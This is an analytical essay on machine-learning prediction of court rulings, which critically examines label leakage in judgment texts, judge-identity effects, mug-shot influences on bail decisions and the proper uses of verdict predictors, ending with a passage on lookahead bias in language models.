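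A cleaner experiment would have a court official write a neutral summary of both sides' submissions before the decision. If the facts section of the judgment still predicted the ruling better than that summary, missing information would be a much less likely explanation for the difference. Until someone does this, the gap between 0.92 and 0.64 is best treated as the combined effect of leaked outcomes and a fuller record.

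### How common the problem is

*Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 law papers from 2014 to August 2023 and appears on Princeton's list of fields with leakage. Only 12 of the papers used data suitable for predicting a future decision, and only seven of those used text. The reviewers could not tell whether the data in three others was suitable because it was private.

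The 12 suitable papers reported accuracies between 56% and 79%. Many of the others reported more than 90%, and one of them reported 99% for French courts. This difference is consistent with the paired test on the Strasbourg cases, although it is not a controlled comparison because the courts, the outcomes and the balance of wins and losses all differ. Even with suitable data, a model may not use the merits of a case. The study that reported 79% predicted asylum rulings from inputs that included the weather and news trends, which existed before the verdict but are not grounds for granting asylum.

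Medvedeva and McBride also explain why the facts in a judgment differ from earlier accounts even when nobody is slanting them. Each side revises its story in response to the other, and witnesses say new things at the hearing. The court then keeps only the facts that bear on the legal rules it considers relevant. Lower-court judges usually have to settle disputes about what happened, so their statement of the facts already contains part of their decision.

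Researchers had practical reasons for using these sections anyway. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021), a collection of Swiss court decisions for testing models, uses the facts because they are the part most like a general description of a case. Court clerks consulted for the paper also estimated that the facts take about 10% of the drafting time and the legal considerations 85%, or 45% and 50% in criminal cases. A model that needed the considerations could therefore be used only after most of the drafting was done. This is a good argument for using the facts section instead of the considerations, but it does not make the facts section a substitute for documents from before the decision.

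Medvedeva and McBride accept training on judgments, as long as the test uses only material that existed before the judgment. They argue that the most reliable test is to predict pending cases and wait for the rulings. They add that which material is suitable depends on the user. The early Strasbourg documents can help an applicant considering a settlement, but not someone deciding whether to apply, because the Court writes them only after it has taken up the case.

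### Removing the leaks from tribunal judgments

Watson and colleagues had no documents from before the decision, so they tried to find and remove the leaks in the UK tribunal judgments. Tribunal judgments are harder to work with than Strasbourg's because the tribunal hears the witnesses itself and decides whom to believe, so there is often no earlier court's account of the facts to use instead.

*The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024) used GPT-4 to extract summaries of the facts from the judgments. For the 1,128 test claims, a human expert read the full judgment and recorded the outcome. Settled and withdrawn claims counted as losses, so a worker who accepted a good settlement could be recorded as having lost.

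The first experiment used the law PhD students' leakage labels. Nearly all the standard classifiers did better on the claims that the students had marked than on the rest. The exception used only single words, so it could not recognise a phrase such as "was unfairly dismissed" as a unit. The marked claims may also have been easier for other reasons, for instance if many failed on a simple procedural point. The unmarked claims may still have contained leaks. The students were told to mark a claim when the text explicitly revealed the outcome, so a summary that leaned towards one side could go unmarked.

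Next, the researchers looked inside their best model, which based its predictions on 5,000 three-word phrases. The 200 phrases flagged as leaks were more likely than the others to have very large weights, although DeepSeek, the language model that had drawn up the list, had no access to those weights. The researchers then tested what the model could do with and without them (scores here are macro-F1 multiplied by 100):

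| Phrases used in training | Phrases available at test | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 5,000 | All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged | Only the 200 flagged | 56.07 |
| All 5,000 | The 4,800 not flagged | 60.85 |
| The 4,800 not flagged | The 4,800 not flagged | 61.62 |

Hiding the flagged phrases from a model that had learned to use them lowered its performance by 1.42 points, and retraining without them recovered more than half of that loss. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use leaks when they are present but can still predict from "genuine legal signals" without them, so researchers can keep using judgments if they audit them first.

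The experiment shows that the model can do without those 200 phrases, but not what it used in their place. After retraining, a model may rely more on the merits, or it may rely on leaks that nobody flagged, and the score would look the same. Suppose a clerk adds two phrases that reveal the outcome to case summaries after each decision, and they nearly always appear together. Deleting one and retraining would barely change the score, because the other carries the same information. Tribunal judgments contain many such substitutes. "The claimant failed to establish" alone contains three overlapping three-word phrases, and a tribunal can express the same finding by writing that it did not accept the evidence. Removing phrases also cannot correct for facts that the tribunal left out because they did not support its ruling.

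The list was also imprecise, since the two legal reviewers often disagreed with DeepSeek and with each other. Watson and colleagues reply that the experiment needs a list that covers most of the strong cues, not a perfectly precise one. But the reviewers' check cannot show that the list does this, because they saw only 10 of the 4,800 phrases that stayed in.

Harmless phrases on the list make the score of 56.07 look like stronger evidence of leakage than it is. One possible example is "unauthorised deduction from", which may only name a type of claim but was among the phrases that pushed the model most strongly towards "win". Leaks missing from the list make the retrained model's score of 61.62 look like stronger evidence of legal signal than it is.

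The differences are also small for a test of this size. With 1,128 claims, an accuracy of around 62% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Comparing models on the same claims reduces the uncertainty, but the gap of 0.65 points between the original and the retrained model could easily be chance. This is compatible with Watson and colleagues' view that the loss is negligible, but the test is too small to estimate the loss precisely.

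The Strasbourg results give the optimistic conclusion some support, because models scored between 0.57 and 0.67 on documents that the Court had written before it ruled, while random guessing would score about 0.5. But from 2016 to 2019, replacing the final facts with those documents lowered scores by between 0.11 and 0.30, while removing the flagged phrases from the tribunal data lowered them by less than 0.01. The courts and models differ, and part of the Strasbourg drop comes from missing information, but 200 phrases probably don't account for all the leakage in the tribunal summaries. The score of 61.62 is still a classification score, because the training and test summaries both came from finished judgments. To find out how well a model could forecast tribunal outcomes, researchers would need the forms on which workers make their claims and employers respond, and these remain largely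 inaccessible.

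## How much can be predicted from who the judge is?

A judge's name exists before the ruling, so it can't reveal the verdict the way the court's own wording can, but it may still predict the verdict. Researchers trained models on the text of Strasbourg judgments and averaged 75% accuracy across nine articles of the European Convention. They also trained models on only the judges' surnames, and these averaged 65%.

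A Chamber of seven judges normally decides a case at Strasbourg, and a Grand Chamber of 17 takes exceptional ones. The researchers represented each case as a list of 185 yes-or-no entries, one per judge, showing who sat. They trained a support vector machine for each article on the same cases as before. They had kept the judges' names out of the text models and did not test the two inputs together, so we don't know whether adding surnames would improve predictions from the text.

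Violations far outnumber non-violations in the Court's judgments, so the researchers randomly dropped violations until the two classes were equal. For Article 2 (the right to life), they had 469 cases with only violations and 71 with only non-violations. They kept 71 of each and set aside a fifth of these for future research, which left 114. Random guessing would score 50%. Predictions from the text beat that by 25 points, and predictions from the judges' surnames beat it by 15.

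The dropped violations served as a second test. For Article 13 (the right to an effective remedy), the surname model classified 79% of them correctly. This is not a strong result, because these cases were all violations and a program that always predicted "violation" would have scored 100%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained text models on older cases and tested them on later ones. Average accuracy on three articles fell from 77% to between 58% and 68%, depending on the gap in time. The surname models' 65% does not show that names work as well as text, because those models were only tested on a random mix of years. They would probably do worse on later cases too, since judges now serve a single nine-year term and the training data includes no cases from judges who joined later.

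### Would the surnames help a forecaster?

Chen (2018), discussing an earlier version of the study, objected that always guessing "violation" would be more accurate than even the text models. About 80% of the outcomes in the data were violations, while the text models were right 75% of the time.

The comparison is a little unfair, because Article 6 accounts for about 40% of those outcomes and has an unusually high violation rate. The study's 75% appears to be an unweighted average over articles. If we average Chen's counts the same way, always guessing "violation" scores 74%.

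Chen is right about the practical problem, though. Suppose the surnames point to the correct outcome in 65% of violations and 65% of non-violations. In a caseload with 80% violations, the odds of a violation are 4 to 1 before we look at the bench. A bench that points to "no violation" lowers them to about 2.2 to 1, so "violation" is still the best guess. The names move the probability of a violation to 68% or 88%, but they never change the forecast. The same is true of a text model that is right 75% of the time, which lowers the odds only to 4 to 3. (A model that is much surer about some cases than others could change a few forecasts.)

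### Four explanations for the 65%

The researchers concluded that the judges in the Chamber influence the decision to a large extent. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because at least four explanations fit the result:

- **Leanings.** Some judges may be readier than others to find a violation, and may persuade their colleagues.
- **Assignment.** The judge from the accused state always sits, so the names partly reveal the country. They also hint at which Section of the Court heard the case, and 17 names reveal a Grand Chamber case.
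- **Time.** The names on a bench roughly date the case, and both the law and the mix of complaints change over the years.
- **Repetition.** The same bench may decide many similar complaints against one state. If a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set, the model can recognise the group by its judges.

Case assignment alone could produce the whole effect. Suppose two benches apply the law identically and without bias, but one hears 100 cases of which 65 are violations, and the other hears 100 of which 35 are. A model that knows only the bench will be right 65% of the time. Country did seem to affect the text models' predictions. "Chechen Republic" was a strong sign of a violation of Article 2, and "Bosnia and Herzegovina" was a strong sign of a non-violation. Deleting such names from the text would not hide the country from a model that also has the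 list of judges.

The results for individual judges are just as hard to interpret. The model linked the Polish judge Lech Garlicki with non-violations of Article 13, where his benches had found 38 non-violations and six violations. It also linked him with violations of Article 14, where his benches had found 36 non-violations and 34 violations. The data did not include how Garlicki himself had voted under either article.

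Random assignment of cases is the best way to separate these explanations. If a court draws judges by lot, each judge gets the same mix of cases on average, so any lasting difference between the verdicts of judges in the same court and period comes from the judges. Without random assignment, the mix can differ a great deal. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) describes an asylum study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta that compared three judges who often granted asylum with three who rarely or never did. Vulnerable claimants, such as minors, went disproportionately to the strict judges.

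The European Court of Human Rights cannot assign judges entirely at random, because the national judge has to sit. But researchers could test whether judges' surnames improve a model that already uses the country, article, Section and year, and they could keep each group of similar complaints entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Better still, they could compare the votes of judges who sat on the same case, since those judges considered the same merits.

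### Trial judges who get their cases at random

The US District Courts, the federal trial courts, assign cases to judges at random. Minnesota's court draws from a virtual deck of cards, each with a judge's name on it. In *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, Mahari and Lera (2024) collected 112,312 civil cases decided by 2,394 district court judges since 1880. Plaintiffs won about 25% of the cases, but one judge sided with them in about 68% (107 of 158) and another in only about 6% (20 of 330).

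To check whether cases were assigned to judges at random, Mahari and Lera compared each judge's mix of case types with the usual mix in the same decade and circuit (one of 12 geographic groups of courts). After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant difference in fewer than 1% of 18,355 comparisons. This is consistent with random assignment, but the check can't detect whether some judges received stronger claims than others.

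Mahari and Lera then trained two models for each of six types of case. One used information about the judge, including gender, workload, the party of the appointing president, and the share of the judge's past cases that plaintiffs had won. The other used the precedents the judge had cited in the first 10% of his or her cases. The researchers compressed the citation counts for 2,403 precedents into 30 numbers per judge and used them to predict the judge's later cases. Both models also used the date and the circuit.

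On test sets with equal numbers of wins and losses, the biographical models were right between 56% and 65% of the time, depending on the type of case. The citation models did about as well or better. Accuracy was higher for the models' most confident predictions, exceeding 70% for some types of case. But the main results don't include a model given only the date and the circuit, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy above 50% comes from the judge.

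The judge's past record does seem to matter. In regressions that controlled for date and circuit, a higher past win rate for plaintiffs predicted more plaintiff wins in all six types of case. That is what we would expect if judges have stable leanings. There are two other possible explanations, however:

- Courts draw lots within a district, while Mahari and Lera controlled only for the circuit, which contains several districts. Manhattan and Vermont are in the same circuit, but their judges draw from different pools of cases.
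- The dataset leaves out cases with no recorded winner, most of which probably settled, and cases without a published opinion. If some judges push harder for settlement than others, the cases that remain are no longer a random sample of those they received.

Mahari and Lera claim that 6–8% of judges, or about 50 of those now serving, may systematically rely on factors outside the case. They tested the citation model on 224 judges, balancing each judge's test cases so that plaintiffs had won half. The model did significantly better than guessing for 22 judges and significantly worse for two, whereas chance would put about 11 in each group. They arrived at 6–8% after correcting for the number of judges tested.

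This test cannot detect a judge's constant preference for one side, which is the simplest kind of leaning. A judge's citation summary never changes, so a model that associates it with plaintiff wins will tend to predict a plaintiff win in all of that judge's cases. If it does, it scores exactly 50% on a set where plaintiffs won half. It can score higher only if its predictions vary between cases, and for a given judge almost the only inputs that vary are the date and the type of case. So the test may detect a judge who favours plaintiffs in injury claims but not in civil rights claims, or a change over time. Mahari and Lera also caution that their work doesn't prove that any specific judge is biased.

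### A separate model for each French judge

Zambrano tested whether a model trained on one judge's rulings predicts that judge better than a model trained on other judges' rulings. The study used 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts about where a child should live after the parents separate. French law gives judges a lot of freedom in these cases. A language model extracted facts from each judgment, such as what each parent requested, which parent the child preferred, and whether there was a history of abuse.

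Zambrano trained 13 specialist models, one for each presiding judge with more than 300 rulings, and a generalist model on the other judges' 11,975 rulings. The judge's identity determined only which rulings each model learned from and was not given to the models as an input.

The paper's abstract compares a macro-F1 of 92.85 for the best specialist with 82.63 for the generalist. But the first score comes from 63 rulings by one judge in Lyon, and the second from 2,376 rulings by many judges. In a second run with a different balance of training data, the same kind of specialist scored 86.54 on those 63 rulings, and the generalist scored 88.59. Zambrano's tables also allow a fairer comparison, with both models tested on the same judge's rulings:

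| Algorithm | Specialist scored higher | Average gain in macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 13 of 13 judges | about 5 points |
| Gradient boosting | 9 of 13 judges | about 3 points |
| Support vector classifier | 9 of 13 judges | about 6 points |

By comparison, removing the parents' requests and the child's preference lowered the generalist's score by about 18 points.

Zambrano takes the specialists' advantage as support for legal realism, the view that personal factors unavoidably shape a judge's rulings. Some of that advantage may come from the court instead, since 11 of the 13 judges sat in only one city. The random forest results for judges who shared a city are mixed. For one judge in Caen, the judge's own model scored 85, a Caen colleague's model 83 and the generalist 79, which suggests a local pattern. For one judge in Lyon, a Lyon colleague's model did slightly worse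 than the generalist.

Siblings may also have helped the specialist. Each child counts as a separate ruling, and the Lyon judge's 311 rulings came from 154 cases. Zambrano held back 20% of each judge's rulings for testing but does not mention keeping siblings together. If the split was random, then for a test child with one sibling, the sibling's ruling had about an 80% chance of being in the specialist's training data. The generalist had no such help because it was trained on other judges' cases.

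The extracted facts also come from finished judgments. A specialist may therefore learn not only how a judge decides but also how the judge describes a parent who is going to lose. Zambrano checked the language model's record of the outcomes against human labels, but not its record of the facts.

Zambrano replaced the judges' names with words from a French dictionary because France restricts such research. Since March 2019, Article L111-13 of the *Code de l'organisation judiciaire* (the code on the organisation of the courts) has prohibited the reuse of judges' and court clerks' names to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. According to Zambrano, the maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Mahari and Lera describe the law as a ban on using algorithms to predict or evaluate judicial behaviour, but the wording Zambrano gives is narrower.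 It covers the use of names, so it would not stop someone from predicting outcomes from the facts of a case.

### When every judge hears every case

All nine Justices of the US Supreme Court normally hear every case, so assignment is much less of a problem there. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016), Katz, Bommarito and Blackman predicted whether the Court would reverse the decision under review and how each Justice would vote. They used only information available before the decision, including details of the case, the lower court and the Justices. Their random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 case outcomes and 71.9% of the Justices' votes. Their earlier version, *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2014), covered thirty Justices between 1953 and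 2013 and reached a similar accuracy.

Base rates are a problem here too. Chen noted that the 2014 model's 70% was about the same as the share of cases in which the Court reverses, and that the model did poorly on close cases. Zambrano cites lower baselines of 63% for always guessing "reverse" and nearly 68% for always guessing that the party bringing the appeal will win. On those figures, the later model's lead is between two and seven points, and only part of that lead can come from who the Justices are.

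A Justice's identity is not label leakage, because it is known before the Court rules and doesn't depend on which side wins. When two Justices vote differently on the same case, the difference can't come from which cases they were given, so it is good evidence that the Justices themselves differ. Whether a predictor *should* use that difference is a separate question.

The surnames at Strasbourg don't contain the verdict either, though a forecaster can use them only once the bench is known.

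The case descriptions are a more likely source of leakage in the Supreme Court data. Legal experts code them by hand shortly after each case, when the result is already public and may affect the coding.

Newer models have higher reported scores. Zambrano lists 74% for a 2019 model based on boosted decision trees and 92% for a 2022 neural network, though the size of the 2022 dataset is unclear. In FantasySCOTUS, an online forecasting game, the players' combined predictions were right in 80.8% of 450 cases. None of these overall scores shows how much the Justices' identities contributed. To find out, researchers would have to retrain a model without information about individual Justices and compare its predictions with the original model's on the same votes.

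## If a cue really sways the judges, is it wrong to use it?

In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be rearrested. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) tested how well they could predict the judge's decision from a photograph of the defendant's face.

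They used 51,751 arrests from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, between 2017 and 2020. One model, made of decision trees, received the charge, prior record, age and gender. The other, a neural network, received only the pixels of the mug shot. The researchers put all of a person's arrests in the same set, so the network could not score well by recognising a face from training. They left 19,009 cases untouched until the journal had accepted the article, and the main findings held up on those cases.

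The two models combined had a ROC-AUC of 0.780, and the photograph alone had 0.625. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the photograph alone achieves 0.125 of the combined models' 0.280 improvement over guessing, or 45%. The photograph's R² (the share of the variation in decisions that a model accounts for) is 0.03, which is 27% of the combined models' 0.11. These figures are the basis for the article's claim that the face accounts for "up to half of the predictable variation".

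That claim is easy to misread. The two models together left 89% of the variation unexplained, so half of the predictable part is a small share of the total. The 45% figure is also for the photograph alone, not for what it adds to the court record. The two overlap, because a face usually shows a person's gender and rough age, which the other model already had.

Even so, the differences are large. Judges detained about 23% of defendants overall, but the rate was 20.4 percentage points higher for the quarter with the highest-scoring photographs than for the quarter with the lowest. The gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

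Ludwig and Mullainathan then checked whether the network had merely rediscovered known biases. They collected each defendant's age, gender, race and skin tone, and had people rate the faces for attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also paid people to guess which of two defendants a judge had detained, and these guesses were right 51.4% of the time. Together, these measures explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. When they were added to a regression of the judges' decisions on those predictions, the network's coefficient fell only from 0.70 to 0.62.

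### Which features of the face mattered?

To find out what the network had detected, the researchers used a second network that generates realistic mug shots. They gradually altered artificial faces to raise the predicted chance of detention, in one example from 13% to 41%. Then they showed 54 people pairs of these faces and asked which face in each pair had the higher predicted chance. Participants were close to guessing at first, but after 30 pairs with feedback they were right 67% of the time. Nearly 40% of them said the faces differed in how well-groomed the person looked.

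The researchers repeated the procedure with pairs matched on grooming. This time about 22% of the comments mentioned how heavy or full the face was. Other participants then rated the real mug shots for both features. Judges more often released defendants who were well-groomed or heavy-faced. Detention rates differed between the top and bottom quarters by 5.5 percentage points for grooming and 7 points for heaviness.

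The evidence is stronger for heaviness than for grooming. When the regression included the other known features, the association with heaviness hardly changed, but the association with grooming fell by about half and was only borderline significant. Together the two features account for about 0.6% of the variation in judges' decisions.

The researchers also ran an experiment to see whether the two features influence decisions. They randomly varied how well-groomed or heavy artificial faces looked, and randomly assigned each face a charge and a criminal record. Participants playing the judge were more likely to detain the less groomed and the thinner-faced defendants. The effects were about as large as raising a defendant's predicted rearrest risk by 4 and 6 percentile points, respectively. The experiment changed the features directly, but the participants were not judges, and Ludwig and Mullainathan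 say only a field experiment could settle the question.

### Why the photograph is not a leak

The police take the photograph before the hearing, so, unlike a tribunal's summary of the facts, it cannot reflect the judge's decision. A forecaster could have the photograph before the decision, and the judge sees much the same face in court.

What remains unclear is whether the face is an improper influence or a sign of something the judge may properly consider. Judges are supposed to assess risk, and perhaps some faces do indicate risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this with a rough calculation. A one-point rise in predicted rearrest risk went with a rise of 0.610 points in detention, and a one-point rise in the network's score went with a rise of 0.696. If judges responded to faces only as a sign of rearrest risk, each point of the network's score would have to correspond to

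0.696 / 0.610 = 1.14 points of rearrest risk

Among released defendants it corresponded to 0.61. Nobody can observe whether the detained defendants would have been rearrested, but the link between face and risk would have to be nearly five times as strong among them to close the gap. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that judges are making a mistake.

That conclusion should remain tentative. The calculation covers rearrest but not flight, which the law also requires judges to consider. For example, a defendant who looks dishevelled may have no fixed address, and a judge could reasonably treat that as a sign of flight risk. The judge may also hear from police, lawyers and relatives, and none of this is in the data. The researchers controlled for mental health and social class, but they measured both by asking people to rate the same photographs.

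If the face does sway judges but should not, whether a model should use it depends on what the model is for.

### Forecasting what a judge will do

A defence lawyer wants to know whether a client is likely to go to jail tomorrow. If judges respond to grooming, a forecast that ignores it will be less accurate, and leaving it out will not make the hearing fairer. The lawyer might also use the information to get the client a razor and a clean shirt. For forecasting, a cue is just as useful if it should not influence judges, provided it is available before the hearing and continues to predict their decisions.

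Even for a forecaster, the photograph is still a shortcut, because the second condition could easily fail. Some courts now hold hearings by video, and appearance may matter less on a small screen. Defendants could also start grooming themselves for the hearing, so that an earlier mug shot would no longer show what the judge sees.

A stronger objection is that forecasts can affect people before any judge rules. Detention makes a guilty plea more likely, and a defendant who expects to be detained may also be more willing to accept a plea deal. In that case, an accurate forecast of a biased detention decision extends the bias to the defendant's decision about the plea.

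Jury selection raises a similar problem. In *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026), simple models predicted jurors' leanings from questionnaires more accurately than the majority vote of professional jury consultants did. The paper warns that accuracy alone does not make such a use legitimate, partly because the constitution limits how lawyers may choose jurors. Those limits apply to what lawyers do with a prediction, so they would hold even if the model were perfectly accurate.

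### Explaining how judges decide

For a researcher who studies judges, removing the photograph would defeat the purpose, because such a study should find influences that no judge mentions. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite studies linking judges' decisions to possible influences of this kind: race, the weather, a defeat for the judge's favourite football team, and whether the hearing falls on the defendant's birthday.

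Explaining decisions takes stronger evidence than forecasting them, however, because a cue that merely accompanies the real cause can help predict a decision but doesn't explain it. The face study therefore needed its controls and its experiment. The judges' surnames at Strasbourg explain little by themselves because they also reveal the country and the period.

Aletras and colleagues drew an explanation of this kind from their Strasbourg models. They contrast formalists, who hold that judges reach their rulings by applying legal rules to the facts, with legal realists, who hold that the rules often leave the answer open, so judges mainly respond to the facts themselves. Their models made better predictions from the facts section, which they counted as some support for realism.

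This inference requires three things to be true:

- The facts section describes what the judges responded to.
- The law section measures legal reasons about as well as the facts section measures facts.
- Judges who followed rules would be harder to predict from facts than judges who did not.

The third claim is false. Bench-Capon's invented pension benefit had six conditions, and a program applied them without exception. A model that had learned the rule could predict every decision from the claimants' facts. The text of the conditions would predict nothing, because it is the same for every claimant. The program would look like a realist judge by the test that Aletras and colleagues used, although it only applies rules.

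The results of Aletras and colleagues fit this reading. In their Article 3 model, a topic about long prison sentences counted towards "no violation", and the Court does usually find no violation in such cases. They report that the most predictive topics mostly match settled trends in the case law. If so, at least some of the facts that predict rulings are legally relevant.

The first requirement fails because the Court wrote the facts section after it had decided. The facts section would predict the ruling well whether a court decided purely on legal grounds and then wrote up the facts its ruling depends on, or reacted to the facts and looked for legal grounds afterwards. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the model's accuracy which kind of court produced the data.

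Aletras and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They say that a sophisticated formalist could also account for the results, and that the few applications that reach a ruling on the merits may be the ones that the legal rules did not clearly settle. Even if the inference were sound, it might therefore apply only to hard cases.

The mug-shot study is better evidence that something other than law influences judges, because the photograph existed before the decision and no rule makes grooming relevant to bail. But the study covers only quick hearings in one county, and it does not show that judges in general care more about facts than about rules.

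### Supplying a standard for new cases

A court might also want to use a model to help decide new cases. The best argument for this is that judges are inconsistent. If a judge's decisions vary with mood or with the previous case, a model trained on thousands of those decisions averages out much of that variation. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that a model of a judge can therefore outperform the judge.

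But averaging does not remove a bias present in all the decisions, and using the model can make that bias worse. Suppose judges detain 20% of tidy defendants and 26% of untidy ones who pose the same risk. A model trained with the defendants' photographs will learn both rates. If the court then detains everyone whose predicted chance of detention is above 23%, it will detain all the untidy defendants and none of the tidy ones, widening the gap from 6 percentage points to 100.

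One way to avoid this problem is to predict the event that the judge is supposed to predict. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, report estimates from earlier research that if courts chose whom to release by predicted risk, crime could fall by 25% with no more people in jail, or the jail population could fall by 42% with no more crime. Such a model learns from what defendants did after their release, so it doesn't predict verdicts.

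Changing the model's target leaves open whether to use the photograph. In the Mecklenburg data, the network's score also predicted rearrest among released defendants, even after controlling for the other known features. A court that cared only about predicting rearrest might want to keep the score. Part of the link may come from the police, since officers decide whom to arrest and may react to faces as judges do. But if some of the link is genuine, the argument for leaving faces out has to be that jailing people for how they look is unjust, regardless of accuracy.

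### What can a prediction tell a judge?

A more modest proposal is to show judges a prediction but leave the decision to them. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, argue that such a prediction is useful in an individual case only if it comes with a legal justification, and that only the justification should then matter to the judge.

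Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it predicts "violation". A judge who has read the file can't infer from that figure that there is an 80% chance that a reasonable judge would find a violation, because the judge knows more about the case than the model's output. Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, illustrate this with names. Suppose 80% of people with an Italian first name are Italian. If all we know about a man is that he is called Giovanni, we can put the chance that he is Italian at 80%, but we can't do so if we also know that his surname is Dutch.

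They then consider the claim that predictors would make courts more consistent, and distinguish three things it could mean:

- **Different judges would decide the same case in the same way.** Making every judge obey the same model would achieve this. But the model may have learned from wrong decisions, and its accuracy would rise to 100% simply because everyone obeyed it.
- **Judges would decide similar cases in the same way.** A model that works from text may treat two cases as alike when a small difference in wording matters a great deal in law, or as different when the difference is legally irrelevant.
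- **Judges would make fewer mistakes in the long run.** Here Bex and Prakken see no objection in principle to following a model, if someone could show that it reduces errors.

Bex and Prakken compare the third case to bank lending. A bank that wants to limit its total losses can rely on statistics about groups of borrowers, while each borrower wants the bank to look at their own circumstances. Bex and Prakken think most legal procedures are meant to consider individual circumstances, as the borrower wants, so a court that followed predictions would have to change its view of what a trial is for.

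A verdict predictor's accuracy measures how often it agrees with judges, so it cannot show that judges would make fewer mistakes by following it. Bail decisions are unusual because later events provide a partial check on them. When the European Court of Human Rights finds no violation, nothing that happens afterwards shows whether it was right.

An explanation might help judges even if the prediction itself does not. Bex and Prakken argue that an explanation must give reasons related to the merits. This rules out models that rely on who the judge is. It also rules out models that count words, because nobody can tell whether their predictions rest on legal grounds. Systems that predict by working through a model of legal reasoning are the most promising, since that reasoning can serve as the explanation. Even then, legal experts would have to rate the explanations, and researchers would have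 to test whether judges decide better with them. Bex and Prakken compare such a system to a law journal, which judges may read for its arguments but should not simply follow.

The weakest point in their case is the assumption that knowing more leads to better decisions. Judges in bail hearings see more than any dataset contains, but according to Dell and Rambachan, algorithms predict flight and rearrest better than judges do. In Michigan, however, 36% of child-protection investigators outperformed an algorithm trained on the recorded characteristics of each case.

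### Prediction as a check on inconsistency

Even without an explanation, a judge can use a prediction to find cases that deserve a second look. The prediction helps if it differs from the judge's decision more often when something has gone wrong, even if the prediction itself is wrong.

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Manchanda, Chen and colleagues tried something similar with 22,361 bail decisions, in which 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, decided whether to release a defendant without a cash payment. For each magistrate, the researchers collected all the small decision trees that fitted the decisions about equally well, then picked out the cases that every tree got wrong. These made up between 2% and 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate.

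They read the hearing records for a sample of these cases. In each one, the explanation was an error in the data, out-of-county charges missing from the data, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but nobody had coded. This supports both sides. The check found errors in the data that are worth correcting, but in many of the cases the magistrate may have had information that the model lacked, as Bex and Prakken would expect.

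Manchanda and colleagues also compared decisions in similar cases. The decisions matched 76% of the time when the same magistrate made both, and about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. Magistrates refused release without payment in 82.5% of all the cases, so two cases picked at random would match about 71% of the time. The 55% is lower than that probably because it comes from a set of cases with a different mix of outcomes, so it should not be read as an overall rate of agreement. The gap between the two figures still suggests that the choice of magistrate matters.

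One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. A model trained on one magistrate's past decisions would treat that magistrate's habit as normal and not flag it, while a model trained on the other's decisions would flag it but could not show which of the two was treating young people correctly. The magistrates would have to discuss the law on age. Bex and Prakken accept using a model this way, to show possible bias across a series of cases rather than to advise on any one of them.

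### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

So far, the merits have included both the reasons a judge gives and the reasons the judge should rely on. If people are often wrong about their own reasons, the ones a judge gives may not be what swayed the judge.

Ludwig and Mullainathan found a hint of this when they asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide whom to detain. The staff mentioned criminal records, judges' misunderstandings of the law and judges' failure to consider defendants' social circumstances. Apart from race, nobody mentioned appearance. The staff then looked at pairs of mug shots and guessed which defendant the judge had detained. Their guesses predicted the decisions about as well as the network did from the same photographs, but overlapped very little with the network's predictions. The staff evidently could use something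 in the faces that they had not mentioned, although they had been describing judges' decisions rather than their own.

The classic evidence on how people explain their own decisions comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. When asked why, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices largely by working out a plausible reason, much as an onlooker would.

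Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that such experiments set people an unfair task. Each shopper saw the stockings once, and the effect of position shows up only when someone compares many shoppers. They argued that researchers should ask when people have access to their reasons, not whether they ever do. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed a partial answer, which is that people can report fairly accurately what they are thinking while they work on a task but are much less reliable when asked afterwards why they did something.

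A written judgment is closer to the unreliable kind of report, since the court writes it to justify a ruling. This matters most when a model is meant to explain how judges decide, because a model that predicts well using only the reasons they give may still be wrong about that, and one that uses a cue no judge mentions may be right. The same problem arises when someone compares two chatbot answers and says that one was more accurate, but was actually swayed by its length.

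Whether a court's stated reasons caused its decision matters less for setting a standard. The reasons are also a public commitment, which the losing side can challenge on appeal and later courts can hold judges to. If a judge was unknowingly swayed by a defendant's face but wrote only about the criminal record, others can still apply the stated rule to the next defendant without looking at the photograph.

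## Can a predictor succeed when the case is withheld or the answer is already known?

Even if researchers remove every trace of a ruling from a case description, they may not have a real forecast, because the ruling may have been in the model's training data. Large language models are trained on text that comes largely from the web, where courts publish judgments and journalists report on them. Deleting giveaway phrases from the input, as Watson and colleagues did with tribunal summaries, does not remove information the model learned in training.

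Lookahead bias arises when a model that is supposed to use only information from before a certain date also draws on what it has learned about later events. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (2024), Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa tested for it with events that nobody could have predicted from the input. For example, they gave a model transcripts of companies' calls with investors from before the COVID-19 pandemic and asked what risks lay ahead. Some of its answers mentioned the pandemic. They warn that telling a model to ignore later events does not reliably prevent the bias.

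### Has the model already read the ruling?

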